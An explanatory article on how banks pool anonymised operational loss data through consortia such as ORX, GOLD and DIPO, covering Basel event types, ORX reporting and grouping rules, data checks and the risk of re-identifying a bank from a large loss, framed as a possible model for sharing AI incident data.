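# Pooled operational loss databases in banking, and what they imply for sharing AI incident data

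## What is operational risk, and why do banks pool their losses?

Operational risk is the risk that a firm loses money because its processes, people or systems fail, or because something goes wrong outside it. A bank that pays out on a forged cheque, sends the same transfer twice or owes a fine for mis-selling has suffered an operational loss. Since about 2000, many banks have sent records of such losses to shared databases, whose operators remove the banks' names and return the combined records to all contributors. Bankers call these databases loss data pools, or consortia. The largest belongs to ORX, an association of banks and insurers. Competitors seldom tell each other about their failures, but banks do so through these pools, which makes the pools a possible model for the newer idea that companies developing AI systems should share records of their own incidents.

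The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards for banks, defines operational risk in *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*. RWA stands for risk-weighted assets, the figure regulators use to work out how much capital a bank must hold. Operational risk is the chance of a loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems", or from events outside the bank. The definition includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties and private settlements. It excludes strategic risk, such as the risk of a bad merger, and reputational risk, so a fine after a scandal counts as an operational loss but the business lost when customers leave does not.

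The collapse of Barings in 1995 is the standard example. Nick Leeson, a trader in the London bank's Singapore office, lost money on bets on Japanese share prices and hid the losses in an account that head office did not watch. He could do this because he also ran the department that settled his trades. By the time his superiors found out, the losses came to more than £800 million, more than the bank's capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for £1. Barings collapsed because an employee deceived it and its controls did not stop him, which makes this an operational loss even though the money was lost in the market. Had he made the same bets openly and within his limits, it would have been a market loss, meaning one caused by prices moving against the bank.

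Kiss and Homolya (2013), in *On the optimal design of operational risk data consortia*, name Barings and a similar fraud at Daiwa Bank in the same year among the cases that made operational risk a subject in its own right. (Homolya had managed the project that set up Hungary's pool.) Basel II, the international accord on bank capital that followed, separated operational risk from market risk and from credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay. Citing the banks' 2012 annual reports, Kiss and Homolya write that J.P. Morgan Chase had allocated $15.9 billion of capital to operational risk and Deutsche Bank €5 billion. These amounts were 18% and 17% of the banks' total economic capital, which is a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs.

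### The seven event types

Banks record operational losses by loss event, which is one occurrence together with all the losses that share its root cause. The Basel Committee sorts these events into seven types. The examples in the table below paraphrase or illustrate the Committee's categories. The two columns of figures come from Coombe's *It's all about data* and describe the 2013 losses of members of ORIC International, a pool for insurers and asset managers.

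| Event type | A plain example | Share of events (ORIC) | Average loss (ORIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | An accountant moves unclaimed client money into her own account | 1.4% | £5,815,850 |
| External fraud | A stranger cashes a forged cheque | 3.9% | £109,233 |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | A dismissed employee wins a discrimination claim | 1.1% | £45,917 |
| Clients, products and business practices | A bank sells savers an investment that does not suit them | 6.4% | £733,918 |
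| Damage to physical assets | A flood wrecks a branch | 0.4% | £258,903 |
| Business disruption and system failures | A software fault stops payments for a day | 7.9% | £165,467 |
| Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk enters the wrong amount | 79% | £443,260 |

Barings would fall under internal fraud, which the Committee says includes transactions an employee deliberately fails to report. Other cases, such as model errors, are harder to classify. A model error belongs under clients and products if the flaw is in something the bank sold, but the Committee lists "model / system misoperation" under execution. Two banks could easily record the same mishap under different types.

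### What one bank's own records leave out

Nearly four in five of ORIC's events were execution errors, which are common enough that a firm of any size can estimate their cost from its own records. Internal fraud made up only 1.4% of events in 2013 but 17% of the money lost, and a single case cost £37 million. A firm that recorded 20 losses a year in the same proportions would have an internal fraud about once every three or four years, and might wait decades for a very large one. It also isn't obvious what will cause a very large loss. The biggest in ORIC's whole dataset, £108 million, arose because marketing literature for a fund described the product incorrectly.

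A single bank's records therefore contain many small losses but few or none of the large ones that most threaten its survival. Barings had no earlier loss of that size in its books, and a bank that suffers one may not survive to record a second. Kiss and Homolya note that a bank may still be exposed to an event that has not yet happened there.

Ten years without a large loss is weak evidence that a bank's risk is low. If a bank has a 1% chance of a ruinous fraud each year, it has about a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. If the annual chance were 0.1%, that figure would be 99%, so the bank can hardly tell the two cases apart from its own history. Fifty banks that each faced the 1% risk would expect to see five such frauds between them over ten years, though this relies on the strong assumption that their risks are similar. In Kiss and Homolya's formal model, a bank does not know its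 own probability of a large loss, and pooling data is valuable only because it improves the bank's estimate. A bank that knew the probability could set aside the right amount of capital without the others' data.

It is less clear which banks gain most. Kiss and Homolya think small banks, with few losses of their own, may be keen to join, while big banks with large internal databases could be reluctant. Steinhoff and Merchant, in *Exchanging times*, a piece on the launch of a German pool, argued that bigger banks need outside data to make up for a limited loss history. These views are compatible because a big bank has many ordinary losses but few severe ones, and under Basel II the big banks were the most likely to have to model the severe ones.

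### Three sources of other banks' losses

Risk managers call a bank's own loss events internal data and those of other banks external data. External data comes from pools, commercial databases of publicly reported losses, and one-off collections by supervisors.

In a pool, firms submit confidential records to an intermediary, called the custodian, and receive the combined data in return. Germany's cooperative banks run one such pool, and parcIT (2024), the company that keeps the data, describes how it works. Each bank enters its loss events in common software, to a common standard. The software extracts the records automatically, without the bank's identity. parcIT checks that the records meet the standard, scales the loss amounts and calculates statistics. The banks then receive anonymised loss records, the statistics and a written report, which they use to assess their own risks.

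Britain's Global Operational Loss Database (GOLD) is not mainly for statistical modelling, according to UK Finance (2022), the trade body that owned it. Each entry records what happened and why, the business activity involved, and which controls failed. A bank whose losses differ from its peers' can use the entries to examine whether its controls are weaker or it has failed to report events internally. A bank planning a new product can look up what that product has cost others. Loss amounts and dates may be useful for modelling, but they would not be enough for either of these purposes.

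Researchers build commercial collections by gathering losses from the press and other public sources and classifying them in the same way as a pool's entries. UK Finance describes one such library, run by the firm RiskBusiness, with more than 50,000 events, and ORX's *About us* describes a similar service that ORX sells, called ORX News. These collections usually name the firm, so readers can judge how far a case applies to their own bank. But losses that a bank absorbs quietly never reach the newspapers, so the collections overstate the share of large and scandalous losses. A pool also contains the quiet losses, at least those above its reporting threshold (the smallest loss that members must report), but its readers don't know which bank each loss came from.

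The remaining source is a supervisor's request to a group of banks for their losses over a set period, usually to study or calibrate a rule. Kiss and Homolya draw on one such survey, published by the Basel Committee in 2009, which found that the banks it covered allocated 7.5% of their Tier 1 capital (the highest-quality kind, mostly shareholders' money) to operational risk. The results of such surveys go out of date. The Basel rules also let a supervisor ask any one bank to report its past losses, sorted into the seven event types, but this only helps the supervisor oversee that bank and gives its competitors no data.

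Pooled loss data also differs from the incident reports that banks must send to the authorities. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to report serious security incidents. *DORA und NIS2 in der Praxis* (2025) describes this duty as one of the foundations that DORA shares with NIS2, the EU's wider directive on network security. The Bundesbank also refers to incidents that the euro area's significant banks report to their supervisor. Each report concerns one event at one named bank. It may arrive while the incident is still going on, so that the supervisor can act, and other banks need not be told.

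A pool works more slowly. Members of ORX upload their losses every quarter, and in its service for insurers, which began in 2015, ORX checks the quality of each batch before releasing it to all participants, according to ORX's *Global Insurance Loss Data Service*. Last quarter's losses can't be used to stop a cyberattack, but they can show a bank how often its peers lose money to data entry errors, and how much, which a supervisor's file of notifications does not. The legal basis also differs. Most of the pools that Kiss and Homolya discuss are voluntary (Argentina, where banks must take part, is an exception), and supervisors have no formal authority over them.

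### How the pools arose

The banks built their pools while the Basel Committee was drafting Basel II. The draft gave them a reason to hurry because it offered the advanced measurement approach (AMA), under which a bank set its operational risk capital with its own model. Risk.net, a trade news service, reported in *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture* that banks using the AMA could end up with a capital charge 25% lower than banks using the standard formula. But the models needed data on severe losses, and Fred Peemoeller, then head of operational risk at Deutsche Bank, told Risk.net that the completeness and accuracy of data were still a major problem for the larger banks.

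GOLD is the oldest surviving pool, and UK Finance calls it the oldest consortium of its kind. The British Bankers' Association opened it in July 2000 with 22 banks, according to Risk.net's *BBA Launches Loss Database, 22 Banks Sign Up*. Planning for ORX, the Operational Riskdata eXchange, began in mid-2001, with 40 banks following the discussions. Its founders meant it to replace earlier ventures in Europe and North America, and they incorporated it in Switzerland because of Swiss data privacy and confidentiality laws. They also made it a condition of entry that a member would see data only for business categories in which it had submitted its own loss history.

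Accounts differ on how many banks founded ORX, but 12 is the best supported number because it comes from reports written close to the event. Before the incorporation, Risk.net wrote of "over a dozen". Its next reports, *ORX database expected early next year* and *ORX seeks to double membership*, both give 12. That figure also fits *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*, which says membership trebled to 36 in the first five years. A later profile, *ORX*, says 10 institutions founded it in 2002.

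ORX started slowly. In August 2002 Peemoeller, by then speaking for ORX, still expected the database to be running by the end of that year, as Risk.net reported in *ORX loss database operational by the end of the year*. The date then slipped to around the start of February 2003, more than six months behind the original plan. Joe Sabatini of JP Morgan, who became chairman when ORX had 15 members, said it needed between 20 and 30. ORX now takes data from more than 100 firms and runs six regional exchanges. Its *C4 2025 loss data published in Agora* mentions Australian, Canadian, Nordic, South African and British ones.

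National associations also set up pools. The Italian Banking Association (ABI) planned its database, DIPO, so that Italian banks could rank themselves against a national average and meet the conditions of the AMA (Risk.net, *ABI to run op risk database next year*). DIPO later had 34 member banks (*Italian banks join op risk loss data sharing platform*), and ABI was renewing its technology two decades on (ABI, *OpRisk and DIPO*, 2023). The Association of British Insurers and the software company SAS launched ORIC for insurers, with members including Legal & General, Standard Life and AXA (Finextra, *ABI and SAS launch operational risk insurance consortium*). Three more insurers joined in early 2010 (Risk.net, *Oric membership increases*). The pools first met as a group in September 2009, when DIPO invited the others to Rome (Pasquini, 2009).

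The Russian IT company T1 launched one of the newest pools, Oriks, in 2022, and 18 banks now supply it with data, according to Interfax's *Эксперты отметили сокращение в два раза объема потерь банков РФ* (2026), a news report that relays T1's own figures.

| Pool | Country or sector | Start | Latest known status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOLD | UK, banks | 2000 | RiskBusiness has run it since 2022 | UK Finance |
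| ORX | International, banks and insurers | 2002 | Active, more than 100 firms submit data | ORX |
| DIPO | Italy, banks | Early 2000s | Active in 2023 | ABI |
| DakOR | Germany, banks | By 2013 | 11 banks in 2013 | Kiss and Homolya |
| DSGV Datapool | Germany, savings banks | By 2013 | Active in 2013 | Kiss and Homolya |
| parcIT's pool | Germany, cooperative banks | By 2024 | Active in 2024 | parcIT |
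| HunOR | Hungary, banks | Project of 2006–07 | Active in 2013 | Kiss and Homolya |
| ABA | US, banks | By 2013 | Active in 2013 | Kiss and Homolya |
| ORIC | Insurers and asset managers | By 2010 | Active in 2014 | Coombe |
| Oriks | Russia, banks | 2022 | Active in 2026, 18 banks | Interfax |

The idea of a Russian pool is older than Oriks. Kiss and Homolya mention that an advisory project of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private business, recommended one in 2009. They also heard secondhand that some Russian bank officers worried about the confidentiality of their data. T1 did not start until thirteen years after the recommendation. It is an IT company, whereas ORX belongs to its members.

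Its figures, which no outside party appears to have checked, are lopsided in the same way as ORIC's. Oriks holds more than 6 million incidents with direct losses of 203.9 billion roubles, an average of roughly 34,000 roubles each. Yet the five largest losses made up 28% of direct losses at the end of 2025, and 16% in the first half of 2026. External fraud accounted for 37% of direct losses in 2026, against about 1% of the money ORIC's members lost in 2013, which helps explain why insurers wanted their own pool. T1 also estimates the banks' operational losses for 2026 at 28.7 billion roubles, almost half the 2025 figure, by scaling up the first six months. Because five events can account for more than a quarter of direct losses, a few large losses later in the year could undo much of the improvement.

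## What does a bank report to the pool, and how is it checked?

A pool's totals depend on what its members count as one loss and how they measure it. If one bank entered 40,000 small refunds separately and another entered a similar set as a single large loss, their data would not be comparable. ORX therefore sets standards that members must follow when they report to the pool, though they can record losses however they like internally.

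According to the trade press article *ORR Innovation Awards*, ORX wrote the original standards in 2004 and took three years to develop their replacement. The rules are easiest to follow in *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock, 2011), an edition prepared for ORX, which ORX revised in July 2012. The current edition, which ORX issued in September 2025, keeps several of the 2011 rules.

### Grouping losses under one root event

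Suppose that on 1 March 2010 a clerk enters the wrong interest rate for one of a bank's credit cards. The bank overcharges 40,000 customers by an average of €150, or €6 million in all. On 12 September 2011 a customer complains and staff find the mistake. The regulator later orders the bank to repay the customers and fines it €3.5 million.

A single refund of €150 was far below the 2011 reporting threshold of €20,000. But members had to group losses that shared an underlying cause and trace them back to the root event, without which none of the others would have happened. One of Laycock's examples, many transactions mispriced because of one incorrect piece of reference data, closely resembles the clerk's mistake. The bank would therefore send ORX one record of several million euros. If it failed to spot the common cause, it would have 40,000 losses below the threshold and report none of them.

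Members could not group losses just because they were alike. If the same clerk made several unrelated mistakes over a year, each was a separate event. A bank also could not add up a month's small losses and report the total, even if it exceeded €20,000. But if a fraudster used one scheme on many victims, the losses counted as one event.

Some events cause losses in several parts of a bank. Laycock's example is a disease outbreak in Hong Kong that costs a bank 1.155 million across three businesses and its corporate centre. The bank would send four records with a common reference number. ORX gave members one version of the data that split such events by business and another that combined them, so a member could still model the outbreak as one event.

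### Measuring the gross loss

Members reported each event's gross loss, which is the sum of its effects on the bank's profit and loss account before any recoveries. The table applies the 2011 rules to the credit card error, using invented amounts.

| Item | Amount | Part of the gross loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Repayments that the regulator orders | €6.0 million | Yes |
| Regulator's fine | €3.5 million | Yes |
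| Outside lawyers | €0.6 million | Yes |
| Staff overtime | €0.3 million | No, an internal cost |
| Software to catch wrong rates in future | €0.8 million | No, an improvement to controls |
| Income lost while the regulator bans new cards | €1.5 million | No, an opportunity cost |
| Insurance payout | €2.0 million | No, the bank reports it separately as a recovery |

The gross loss is €10.1 million, although the error cost the bank €12.7 million before insurance. Most of the difference is forgone business, which the gross loss excludes and which is hard to measure.

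The repayments count only because the regulator ordered them. If the bank had found the mistake and repaid its customers unprompted, ORX would have treated the €6 million as a timing error and left it out, since the repayments would have returned the bank's accounts to where they would have been without the mistake. ORX did count restitution after regulatory action, on the grounds that it resembled a backdated change in the law. The two rules overlap, and a bank could argue that the refunds were a timing error even here, which would cut its reported loss to €4.1 million. Because of these rules, the pool also missed many overcharging errors that banks found and corrected themselves, so it probably understated how often banks get prices wrong.

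ORX also left out losses that banks recovered quickly. If a bank paid the wrong party and recovered the whole sum within five business days of booking the loss, ORX counted the loss as zero and regarded the event as a near miss. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) keeps this rule, requiring banks to leave out of their own records any loss they fully recover within five working days.

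Slower recoveries did not affect whether an event passed ORX's threshold. A bank that lost €50,000 and recovered €40,000 a month later still had to report the event. By contrast, the EU's calculation of a bank's annual operational risk loss adds up net losses of at least €20,000 or €100,000, depending on the provision that applies. The same event would count as a €10,000 loss and be excluded. These thresholds appear in the *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025) from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed banking rules for the EU.

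### Dates and corrections

Each record carried the dates of occurrence, discovery and recognition. The credit card error occurred on 1 March 2010 and was discovered on 12 September 2011. The date of recognition is the day a cost first reaches the bank's accounts. If the bank books its first lawyers' bill on 20 January 2012, the error counts as a loss for the first quarter of 2012, nearly two years after the clerk made it.

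Members sent in their data for that quarter between 21 May and 1 June 2012. Suppose that by the end of March the bank had booked €0.1 million in legal fees and a €5 million provision (money set aside for an expected cost). Its record would show a gross loss of €5.1 million. After the regulator's decision in the autumn, the bank would raise the figure to €10.1 million.

The bank could make this change because members sent ORX their whole loss history every quarter, which for founding members went back to January 2002. Members could correct any old record as they learned more, normally changing the amount but not the dates. The pool's total for early 2012 would therefore rise by €5 million later in the year, and anyone who used the most recent quarters had to expect them to grow. More than 80 banks now take part in this quarterly cycle, according to ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service*.

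### Codes, income and causes

Members also had to code each event so that others could find similar ones. The codes below follow the 2011 edition and its companion volume, *Operational Risk Reporting Standards Appendix* (Laycock, 2011).

| Field | Code for the credit card error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Business line | Retail banking, card services | The error began in this business |
| Event type | Execution, delivery and process management | A clerk entered data incorrectly |
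| Product | Retail credit | The customers were borrowing on a card |
| Process | Market products or services | This category includes producing standard rates and prices |
| Country | A two-letter code | The loss occurred there, wherever the bank booked it |

Banks can classify even a simple mistake differently. Another bank might put the error under the delivery of products if it thought the clerk was setting up accounts, not publishing a price. The event type could also change, because members had to classify an event that led to a legal dispute by the underlying allegation. If the regulator accused the bank of noticing the overcharge and keeping quiet, the event would probably move to clients, products and business practices, and members who looked only at execution errors would miss it.

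ORX also needed an exposure indicator to compare banks of different sizes, and it used gross income. This is roughly the interest a bank earns minus the interest it pays, plus its net income from fees and other business. Members reported it every quarter for each business line. If the card business had a gross income of €400 million in a year, the error would cost it about €2.50 per €100 of income. The income had to cover the same activities as the losses, so a member that did not report its American losses had to leave out its American income too. ORX's *Annual Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Report* (2024) still gives total losses as a percentage of income. Income is an imperfect measure of exposure, because a bank that raises its fees earns more without handling more transactions that could go wrong.

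None of these codes records why the event happened. Laycock placed causes outside the event types, and in 2011 ORX asked for them only when the gross loss reached €10 million. The member then chose up to three alleged causes from a list grouped under external causes, staff, governance and structure, processes, and internal system failures. It also gave the legal jurisdiction, the type of claimant, the bank's role and how volatile conditions were at the time. These details helped other members decide whether a large loss was relevant to them. The credit card error, at €10.1 million, is just above the threshold. If the loss had been €9.9 million, other members would have seen that a bank lost money on a card product through an execution error, but not whether it blamed the clerk, a missing check or its software.

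### The boundary with credit and market risk

When a borrower defaults because the bank made a mistake, the loss is both a credit loss and an operational loss. In 2011 ORX asked members to review every credit loss above €500,000 for an operational component, and to report that component if it was €20,000 or more. Suppose a bank lends €2 million against a warehouse worth €1.2 million, and its staff forget to register the bank's claim on the building. If the borrower defaults, the operational component is the €1.2 million of collateral that the bank can't seize. Losses on loans obtained by fraud or approved by a faulty scoring model could also count.

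Members had to flag losses that their credit risk calculations already covered, so that a bank would not hold capital twice for the same loss. A member that could not separate the operational component reported the whole loan as a credit loss with an operational cause. Laycock accepted that banks would separate operational from credit losses in different ways, partly because their accounting standards varied.

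For market losses, ORX mostly looked at whether the failure happened inside the bank. Rogue trading like Leeson's counted as an operational loss, and so did a trader buying when he meant to sell. A loss on Enron shares after the company's fraud did not count, because the failure was at another company. If a trader exceeded a limit, the bank reported only the loss on the excess. For a mistaken trade, the bank reported the loss in market value when it found the mistake, plus the cost of closing the position. If it then held the shares in the hope of a better price, it could not adjust the amount for later gains or losses.

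For calculating a bank's minimum capital, the Basel II rules kept operational losses within lending under credit risk but counted operational losses on the trading floor as operational risk. A pool that followed only the capital rules would have left out many lending errors, so ORX collected them with a flag.

### Provisions for lawsuits

ORX normally required members that made a provision for a specific event to include it in the gross loss and to adjust the figure as the provision changed. But a bank that was being sued could wait until the case was settled, which could take years, before reporting the provision. The exception existed because of discoverability, the risk that the other side could obtain the bank's records in court and learn how much it expected to pay. The bank still had to report legal fees as it incurred them and any provision it had already made public.

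A bank also had to wait to report if only the outcome of a legal case could show whether there had been an operational event. In Laycock's example, a bank dismisses a trader for rogue trading after a loss of €10 million, and the trader denies wrongdoing. Until the case ends, the bank does not know whether it has suffered a fraud or just a bad trade, so it reports neither the loss nor the legal fees. If a bank set aside one sum for several events and had not worked out the cost of each, it reported nothing until it finished investigating.

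These exceptions made it easier for banks to report legal losses at all, but they also meant that a record might show only lawyers' fees for several years and then jump by hundreds of millions. The pool's latest figures therefore probably under-represented big legal losses, even if every member followed the rules.

### How ORX checked the data

ORX assessed each quarterly delivery on timeliness, format, completeness, compliance with the standards, and how quickly the member answered questions about it. Before releasing the data, ORX ran automated tests on it and passed the results to its custodian, the accounting firm PwC, which contacted the banks whose records looked odd. PwC relayed the answers to ORX and its Quality Assurance Working Group, and the group decided whether the data was good enough to publish. ORX also monitored the use of "corporate items", a category for events at head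 office. It expected members to put less than 10% of their events or losses there, so that they would not use it to avoid naming the business responsible.

ORX also reviewed members' data periodically and ran an annual attestation, in which each member had to review the quality of its data with the help of an independent party. That party did not have to be an auditor and could be someone from the bank's own credit department who had experience of classifying data.

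Tests of this kind are good at finding a misplaced decimal point or a missing date, but much weaker at finding a loss that a bank never recorded, because there is no record to query. Laycock admits a similar problem with errors that a trader absorbs in the day's trading result, or that a bank makes up for by waiving a fee. The general ledger may not show these losses in full, so members could not check them as thoroughly as other losses, and ORX asked only for those that the bank had disclosed internally and could trace. ORX's cyber service now has a data dictionary that summarises the automatic checks on formats and mandatory fields.

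### What changed in 2025

The September 2025 edition of ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* keeps the business lines, event types, products, processes and extra fields for large losses. It adds "risk theme flags", industry loss events and the ORX Reference Taxonomy, a newer classification of event types and causes. ORX introduced the taxonomy to its loss data together with Agora, a new data exchange platform that it planned to launch by the end of 2025.

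Flags let a bank record more about an event than the single type the older scheme allows. If criminals break into a supplier's computers and use what they find to steal from a bank, the bank records the event as external fraud, and members who want to know what cyberattacks or suppliers cost them can't find it by its type. The bank can now also mark the record with the cyber and third-party flags. ORX has flags for climate and resilience too. Industry loss events seem to serve a related purpose, marking losses that many banks suffer from one outside cause. ORX had already begun tagging coronavirus losses in 2020, and it collected 568 of them, worth €3.4 billion, according to Financial IT.

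Causes matter more in the new scheme, since ORX now has a taxonomy for them. Requiring members to give a cause for every loss, not just those above €10 million, could make the records considerably more useful for prevention. This isn't guaranteed, because a cause is often a matter of opinion, as Laycock pointed out about the large losses.

### The European taxonomy

While ORX was revising its categories, the EBA was revising those in the EU's banking rules. Both were replacing a dated scheme. Carrivick noted in his *ORX Response to EBA consultation on establishing an operational risk taxonomy* that the Basel II event types were more than 20 years old. The EBA published its final draft in August 2025, and the Commission adopted the rules in May 2026. They came into force on 23 September 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a legal blog.

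The EBA kept the seven Basel event types and divided them into 26 subtypes. It started from the subtypes that banks already used, adopting those that fell under a single event type and splitting those that fell under several. It then merged most of the small subtypes, using past losses as a guide, but kept a few that it thought would matter more in future. Each event gets one type and one subtype. There is no "other" category, so a bank that can't decide must choose the most relevant one.

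The new subtypes help classify the model errors that were hard to place under Basel II. If the credit card rate had come from a pricing model with a wrong formula, the error would belong to "model methodology", under clients, products and business practices. If the formula was right but staff had entered it into the system wrongly, the error would belong to "model implementation and use", under execution. The Commission adds that an error caused by an AI system inside a model could also count as model risk. The clerk's mistake is still ambiguous, because the definitions don't clearly favour either a processing failure or a data management failure.

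Banks must also assign every attribute (the EU's term for a flag) that applies. There are 15, of which four identify the business line. The others include model risk, third-party risk, cyberattacks and greenwashing. No attribute is specific to AI, so a supervisor looking for AI losses would have to search under model risk or technology risk and read the results. Even so, WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* reports that experts think the flags will let banks track AI risks.

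A bank that belongs to ORX and operates in the EU has to classify its losses under both schemes. In October 2025, ORX published a mapping that converts each taxonomy into the other. ORX says the EBA moved closer to the ORX scheme after consultation, for example by adding a subtype for data privacy breaches. Firms that use the whole ORX taxonomy can work out most of the EU categories from it, according to ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025). ORX has an interest in describing its scheme as compatible, but the claim is plausible because the EBA built its subtypes from those the industry was using.

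### The separate standard for cyber events

The codes for an ordinary loss leave out most of what a security team wants to know about a cyberattack. ORX runs a separate service for cyberattacks, with rules set out in its *Cyber Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2026). Banks that subscribe record the type of event, the attacker (the "threat actor"), the method of attack and which controls failed, and they also report exposure indicators. A bank could use these records to check whether it relies on a control that has failed elsewhere, which it could not learn from a loss amount and an event type.

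An attack can reveal a failed control without costing the bank anything. The 2011 banking standards excluded such attacks from the pool, because members reported only events that reduced their profits, with a minimum loss of €20,000. The cyber service may accept them, since ORX's public description refers to "cyber events" without mentioning a minimum loss. But ORX gives the full standard only to subscribers, and the public description is not enough to show that banks report these attacks.

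## How is the identity of the reporting bank hidden?

A pool removes the bank's name from every record, but someone could sometimes still work out whose loss it was by studying the remaining fields or comparing one quarter's release with the next. Kiss and Homolya distinguish between anonymity towards other banks, towards the custodian, and towards third parties such as supervisors. A pool can offer one of these without the others.

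### Four protections in ORX's rules

Four of the 2011 rules that Laycock sets out protect members from each other, and each blocks a different way of identifying a bank.

One way ORX hid banks' identities was to use PwC as a go-between for queries about odd-looking records. If ORX had contacted the banks directly, its staff would have learned which bank had submitted each suspicious record, and very large losses are likely to look suspicious. PwC still knew the source, so members had to trust one accounting firm.

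Members reported the country of each loss, but ORX returned only the region. If only one member had a trading business in Hungary, a trading loss marked "Hungary" would identify that bank, whereas one marked "Eastern Europe" could belong to several. Laycock says ORX drew the regions to have "critical mass", meaning enough activity to make any one member hard to pick out.

The third rule concerned new members, who bring years of old losses. If the March release holds 500 Western European losses from before 2010, the June release holds 620, and only one bank joined in between, nearly all of the 120 extra losses must be its own. ORX therefore accepted old histories only in special quarters, when at least four banks were submitting them together. It treated histories that came with a merger or an acquisition the same way. This protection is modest. If only one of the four banks operates in Africa,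 its African losses can be identified by region, and any three of the four could subtract their combined records to find the fourth's.

A bank that left could not withdraw its data. Otherwise, anyone could have identified its records by comparing the releases before and after its departure and seeing which were missing. Laycock gives a second reason, that the remaining members' historical data would not suddenly shrink. The drawback for the departing bank is that its rivals can keep using its loss data indefinitely.

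It is less clear which of these rules apply today. ORX's *Operational risk loss data exchange* still describes the quarterly uploads as anonymous. *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements paper that analyses ORX's records, reports that the regional grouping was in use for data up to the end of 2017. It lists six regions and says the busier ones can be divided further. But ORX doesn't mention PwC, the four-bank minimum or withdrawal in its public descriptions of its loss data service and its new platform, Agora. ORX has good reason to keep all three, because the methods they guard against still work. PwC's role is the most likely to have changed, since ORX planned to automate more of the quality checks in Agora.

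### Should the custodian know who reported?

ORX's use of PwC is a compromise between two simpler designs. The custodian of Italy's DIPO knows which bank sent each loss, while the custodian of the American Bankers Association (ABA) pool does not. Kiss and Homolya describe both but cover DIPO in much more detail, with information from Claudia Pasquini, who worked there.

If a bank enters a loss of €400,000 as €4 million, DIPO's custodian can ask the bank whether the figure is right. A custodian that doesn't know which bank sent the record can see that the amount is unusual, but it can't check the figure unless the software can relay a question to the anonymous sender. Otherwise it has to keep a doubtful record or discard what might be a real loss.

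The difference is greater when a record is missing. DIPO cross-checks its members' reports against other databases. If newspapers report a €50 million fraud at a member bank and the bank has not reported it to DIPO, DIPO can ask why. The ABA's custodian might notice that no record resembles the fraud, but it could not tell whether the bank had left it out or reported it under another type or amount.

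The drawback is that anyone who stole DIPO's files could learn which bank suffered which loss, while a thief at the ABA would get records without names. The member banks also know that Italy's central bank, the Banca d'Italia, sometimes asks DIPO for data. Kiss and Homolya say the arrangement depends on mutual trust between the banks and the custodian, so it may not work in a country where banks fear that the custodian will pass their losses to the supervisor. The supervisor's access also affects how honestly banks report.

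Under ORX's arrangement, PwC knew which bank had submitted the data and could contact it, so the working group that judged the data didn't need the bank's name. Going through PwC took extra time, and because a slow reply from one bank could delay the release for everyone, ORX graded members on their response times.

### Matching a large loss to a press report

None of these designs can hide a loss that has been in the newspapers. Kiss and Homolya say that big operational losses generally reach the press eventually. A headline may then be enough to find the record. For example, "HSBC hit with $400m external fraud loss", in the Risk.net listing *Operational Riskdata eXchange Association (ORX)*, gives the bank, the size and the event type.

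In an invented case, a newspaper reports in early 2016 that a bank in Budapest has lost about €180 million to a ring of borrowers who used forged documents, and a member of the pool wants to find the record. The records that Aldasoro and colleagues received showed the region, business line, event type, gross loss, exact dates and whether the bank was large, medium or small. The member can filter on these fields, and the made-up counts below show how quickly the number of matching records falls.

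| Filter | Records left |
|---|---|
| Eastern European losses booked in 2015 | 3,000 |
| External fraud | 1,100 |
| Commercial banking | 90 |
| €100 million or more | 1 |

The last record shows a loss of €181.4 million, which is close enough to the newspaper's figure. The first three filters would also narrow the search for a €30,000 fraud, but they would leave dozens of similar records, and no newspaper would have reported the fraud. Very large losses are the most useful records in a pool because they are rare, but their rarity also makes them the easiest to identify.

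The member already knew about the loss, so the harm comes from the rest of the record. If the bank had told its shareholders that it discovered the fraud in January 2016, but the record gave a discovery date of 9 November 2015, a member who matched the record to the bank would see the contradiction. Under the 2011 rules, the bank also had to report the alleged causes of a loss this large, and if it blamed its own governance, it would not want the people suing it to know. It had to report the legal jurisdiction too. If ORX passed that on at country level, it would undo the regional grouping for the losses that most needed it.

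Aldasoro and colleagues say that they could not link any loss to a specific bank. That is true of the records alone, but a reader can combine them with other sources. ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026), a brochure for prospective customers, links to a list of members and subscribers, so the possible banks are known. ORX also uses its new taxonomy for both the pooled losses and the public stories in ORX News, partly so that firms can compare the two. ORX keeps the collections separate, and its *ORX News* column on Risk.net says that it uses only public sources and has not confirmed the information with members. But a firm that subscribes to both services can compare them itself.

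### What blurring the record would do

The pool could make the match harder by publishing less precise records. The table shows how each change would affect the Budapest case. It assumes that three other external frauds in Eastern Europe that year cost between €20 million and €25 million each, and that two at banks elsewhere in Europe cost between €100 million and €250 million each.

| Change | Effect on the match | Cost to other users |
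|---|---|---|
| Round to the nearest €10 million | None, as it is still the only loss near €180 million | Small for losses of this size |
| Show the amount only as "€20 million or more" | Four candidates | Nobody can tell a €20 million loss from one nine times as large |
| Hold the record back for two years | The match works two years later | Members learn of the fraud late |
| Give the year of each date, without the day | None | Nobody can measure accurately how long the fraud went unnoticed |
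| Replace "Eastern Europe" with "Europe" | None, because the exact amount still picks it out | A Hungarian bank can't tell whether the loss came from a market like its own |
| Use "Europe" and a band of €100–250 million | Three candidates | Both the region and the exact amount are gone |

Rounding and wider regions do little separately, because a reader can use whichever field is still precise. Both have to be applied, which makes the record much less useful. Even with three candidate banks, a reader has a one in three chance of guessing correctly, and the size tag might improve those odds.

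Delay is more useful than the table suggests when the danger is temporary, such as a police investigation or a run by depositors. Some delay happens anyway, since banks in the data Aldasoro and colleagues studied took an average of 251 days to discover a loss and another 184 to book it. A record may therefore reach the pool more than a year after the event. They could measure those lags only because the records had exact dates.

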